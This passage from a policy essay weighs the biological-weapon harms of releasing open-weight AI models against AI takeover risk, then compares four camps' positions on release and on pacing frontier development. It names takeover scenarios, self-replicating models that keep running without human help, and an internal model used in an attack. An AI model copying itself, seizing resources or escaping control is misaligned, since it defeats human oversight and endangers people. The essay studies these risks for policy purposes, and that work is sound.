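|---|---|---|
| 20% (Greenblatt's figure) | 1.64 billion | 0.006% |
| 1% | 82 million | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 12% |
| 0.001% | 82,000 | No cut is large enough |

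People who disagree about takeover can therefore accept all of Greenblatt's claims about biology and still reach the opposite conclusion. The table counts only people alive now, so anyone who also values future generations will give takeover more weight.

### Why a tiny change reverses the verdict

If open release instead raised takeover risk by a few thousandths of a percent, it would add as many expected deaths as a year of biological attacks. It could easily raise the risk that much by speeding up AI research, since outside developers can build on the published weights. Greenblatt accepts that this speedup is probably harmful.

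Suppose safety research and public awareness cut the expected death toll by 0.05%, saving 820,000 lives on average, while faster AI research raises it by 0.03%, adding 492,000 deaths. Counting the 100,000 biological deaths as well, release saves a net 228,000 lives. If faster research raises the toll by 0.05% instead, the two effects cancel and release causes a net 100,000 deaths. At 0.07%, it causes a net 428,000. I invented these percentages, and nobody can measure differences that small.

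The verdict therefore depends on which effect is larger. Greenblatt is optimistic because he thinks open weights help safety research somewhat more than they help AI research in general. That is plausible for the leading companies, which already have better models of their own to build on, but less so for smaller developers, who gain a starting point they couldn't afford to train. A rough sense that one effect is larger is weak support for a policy that would cause an expected 100,000 deaths a year.

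### What Greenblatt concludes

Greenblatt thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh the harms, but he declines to campaign for it. He describes release as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He would consider it an aggressive act by a single company unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had decided on it. He also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against these releases, partly because open models are popular and a campaign would be politically damaging.

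Instead, he wants companies to keep their safety promises, test models properly and reduce the harm. He guesses that removing virology from the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, lowering the estimate to between 33,000 and 50,000 deaths a year. Much better screening of DNA orders could eliminate most of the risk at this level of capability, though not once AI can help invent new weapons.

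His verdict turns against open weights at higher levels of capability:

- **AI research.** The model can speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast.
- **Independent survival.** The model can copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help.
- **Weapons research.** The model can significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons. Greenblatt is less certain about this case than about AI research.

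The first of these may not be far off. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic doesn't measure quite what Greenblatt had in mind, but it suggests that the company's internal models were near or past his threshold. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by months, so an open model with similar abilities could plausibly appear in 2027.

Better access for outside researchers would also weaken the case for open weights, because much of the research benefit would then be available without releasing the weights. Confidence that governments and companies would handle later risks well would weaken it too.

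### Four positions and the beliefs behind them

Most people who take a position on release don't calculate expected deaths. The AI Futures Project opposes delaying release unless development slows too. "AI as Normal Technology," a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, favors resilience over restriction. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang want to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Dario Amodei wants laws that slow the most advanced development.

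| Position | Factual belief that carries it | What would count against that belief |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | The AI that does a company's research largely determines whether a later model takes over | Evidence that people can reliably correct a successor's goals before its release |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI changes society over decades, while people keep control of important decisions | Organisations quickly handing such decisions to AI |
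| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Advanced AI can be as dangerous as weapons of mass destruction, and states can limit who gets it | Attackers obtaining restricted capabilities within months anyway |
| Amodei | Careful developers can make the risks very small if they have somewhat more time | Serious faults that persist despite the extra time |

### Delaying release only if development slows

The AI Futures position gives most weight to what happens inside the company before a release, but *Beware delaying public deployment* also considers misuse. According to the essay, delay probably reduces misuse at first, has an unclear effect in the medium term, and probably makes things worse in the long run. The essay suggests that by then the worst weapons may come from superintelligent AI, and that defences against today's threats will matter less than how well society has managed AI in general.

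The essay takes seriously a strategy of always keeping public models well behind, so that defenders have a permanent head start, but objects that companies might not stick to it. If a much better model then reached the public all at once, people would be less prepared than if they had seen gradual improvement.

It also raises the concern that making companies pay for the harm their models cause might delay release without affecting internal use, on the grounds that internal use does no direct harm. But the attack on Hugging Face has since shown that it can. The attack came mainly from an internal model, so liability could discourage careless internal use too.

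Others have proposed making this position a rule. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* (November 2026), Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton argues that this would let outsiders see how fast AI is improving without depriving companies of revenue, but accepts that it wouldn't slow development enough by itself. In *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), AdamYedidia summarises Patel's reasoning for a similar proposal: releasing a model publicly is risky, but using it to build its successor is riskier, so a company should take the smaller risk first.

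That ordering doesn't hold for every danger. A model that could teach an amateur to make a virus might be safe if only a few hundred vetted researchers could use it, but disastrous if anyone could download it. The rule makes the most sense for the risk that a model has the wrong goals, and the least for the risk that some users will deliberately do harm with it.

### Resilience instead of restriction

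Narayanan and Kapoor would reject Greenblatt's calculation because they regard its probabilities as personal judgements with little basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but neither method works for AI takeover. Greenblatt's result supports their objection, because it changes with differences in those probabilities far smaller than anyone's uncertainty about them.

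Narayanan and Kapoor instead favor policies that help across many possible futures. They define resilience as reducing both the chance that a shock causes harm and the severity of that harm. Early-warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government would help whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. Open releases might not, so they are more cautious about those.

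They also doubt that safeguards inside a model can do much. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because the request needn't reveal the criminal's plan. They would rely mainly on defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters and browser protections. For biological weapons, they point to controls on materials and equipment, which work whether an attacker learned the method from AI or from the internet.

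The expectation of slow change supports this argument, because institutions need time to build such defences. Narayanan and Kapoor cite electricity, which took decades to raise factories' productivity because owners had to redesign the buildings. They wrote in 2025 that they knew of no rapid adoption of AI for highly consequential tasks, and named the speed of adoption as something to monitor.

Evidence since then is mixed. Regular use of AI is now common among US federal employees, but using a chatbot regularly isn't the same as letting it make decisions. Project Glasswing fits their account of slow organisations better, since fixing flaws lagged far behind finding them. But it also exposes a weakness in their argument that AI will favour defenders in cybersecurity. If organisations adapt slowly, they will also be slow to improve their defences, while a criminal can adopt a new tool overnight.

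### Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, compares advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It recommends that governments track the most powerful chips, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards, so that terrorists can't obtain the most dangerous capabilities. It relies on deterrence between major powers, since a state that tried to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its projects.

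*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites the paper as an example of the "dominance doctrine", the view that AI which automates its own research could turn a small lead into an unbeatable one, and that whoever has it could disarm everyone else. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and warn that it could use AI surveillance to make a totalitarian government permanent.

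The belief that sole possession of advanced AI is so dangerous is a weaker argument for secrecy than it may appear, because a company that kept its best model to itself would add to that danger. The argument for restriction is much stronger for a capability that a terrorist could use alone, such as making a pathogen, than for one that mainly helps rivals keep up.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread, and that enforcing limits would require ever harsher measures as training gets cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that open models lag only a short time behind in hacking supports their argument. But even a short delay can be worthwhile, and the lag in biology might be longer if developers of open models filtered their training data.

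### Slowing the frontier

In September 2026, Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that work on preventing harm could no longer keep up with AI's capabilities, partly because progress had accelerated since the summer. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the most advanced development as a whole.

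Under these proposals, companies would assess each frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. A government agency could block training runs as well as releases. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Amodei had considered limiting the computing power companies use for research, but now prefers to stop models that reach a given capability without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh notes that this comes close to a licence to train.

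Amodei opposes a general pause, and the proposals aren't an argument against open weights as such. In *Our position on open-weights models*, published in July, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said Anthropic had never sought to ban them. The main fear he described was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights.

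Anthropic has begun applying some of the proposals to itself. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the company postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks and won't use a new frontier model to improve future ones until 14 days after training. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse.

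This is only partly reassuring by the AI Futures standard. Development is slowing, but the pause on release has no fixed end, while after two weeks the company's researchers can use a new model to help build its successor. If the classifiers take several months, the gap between the models used inside the company and those available to the public will grow.

Critics disagree with Amodei for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. This is a good reason to distrust voluntary limits but a weaker objection to the laws Amodei has since proposed, provided Anthropic doesn't write them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the proposals but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that the right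 choices can make the risks very small.

Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's position in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. A slowdown in one country probably can't last long enough, because the United States isn't that far ahead of China. The project would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, it would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

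This disagreement is mostly about how long alignment will take. Amodei's speed limits might provide enough time if it takes a year or two, and release could follow once the safeguards were ready, but a delay of 14 or even 90 days is far too short if it takes decades. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't name a test result that would persuade it. An earlier sign may come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its progress on security and alignment is good enough to start training.
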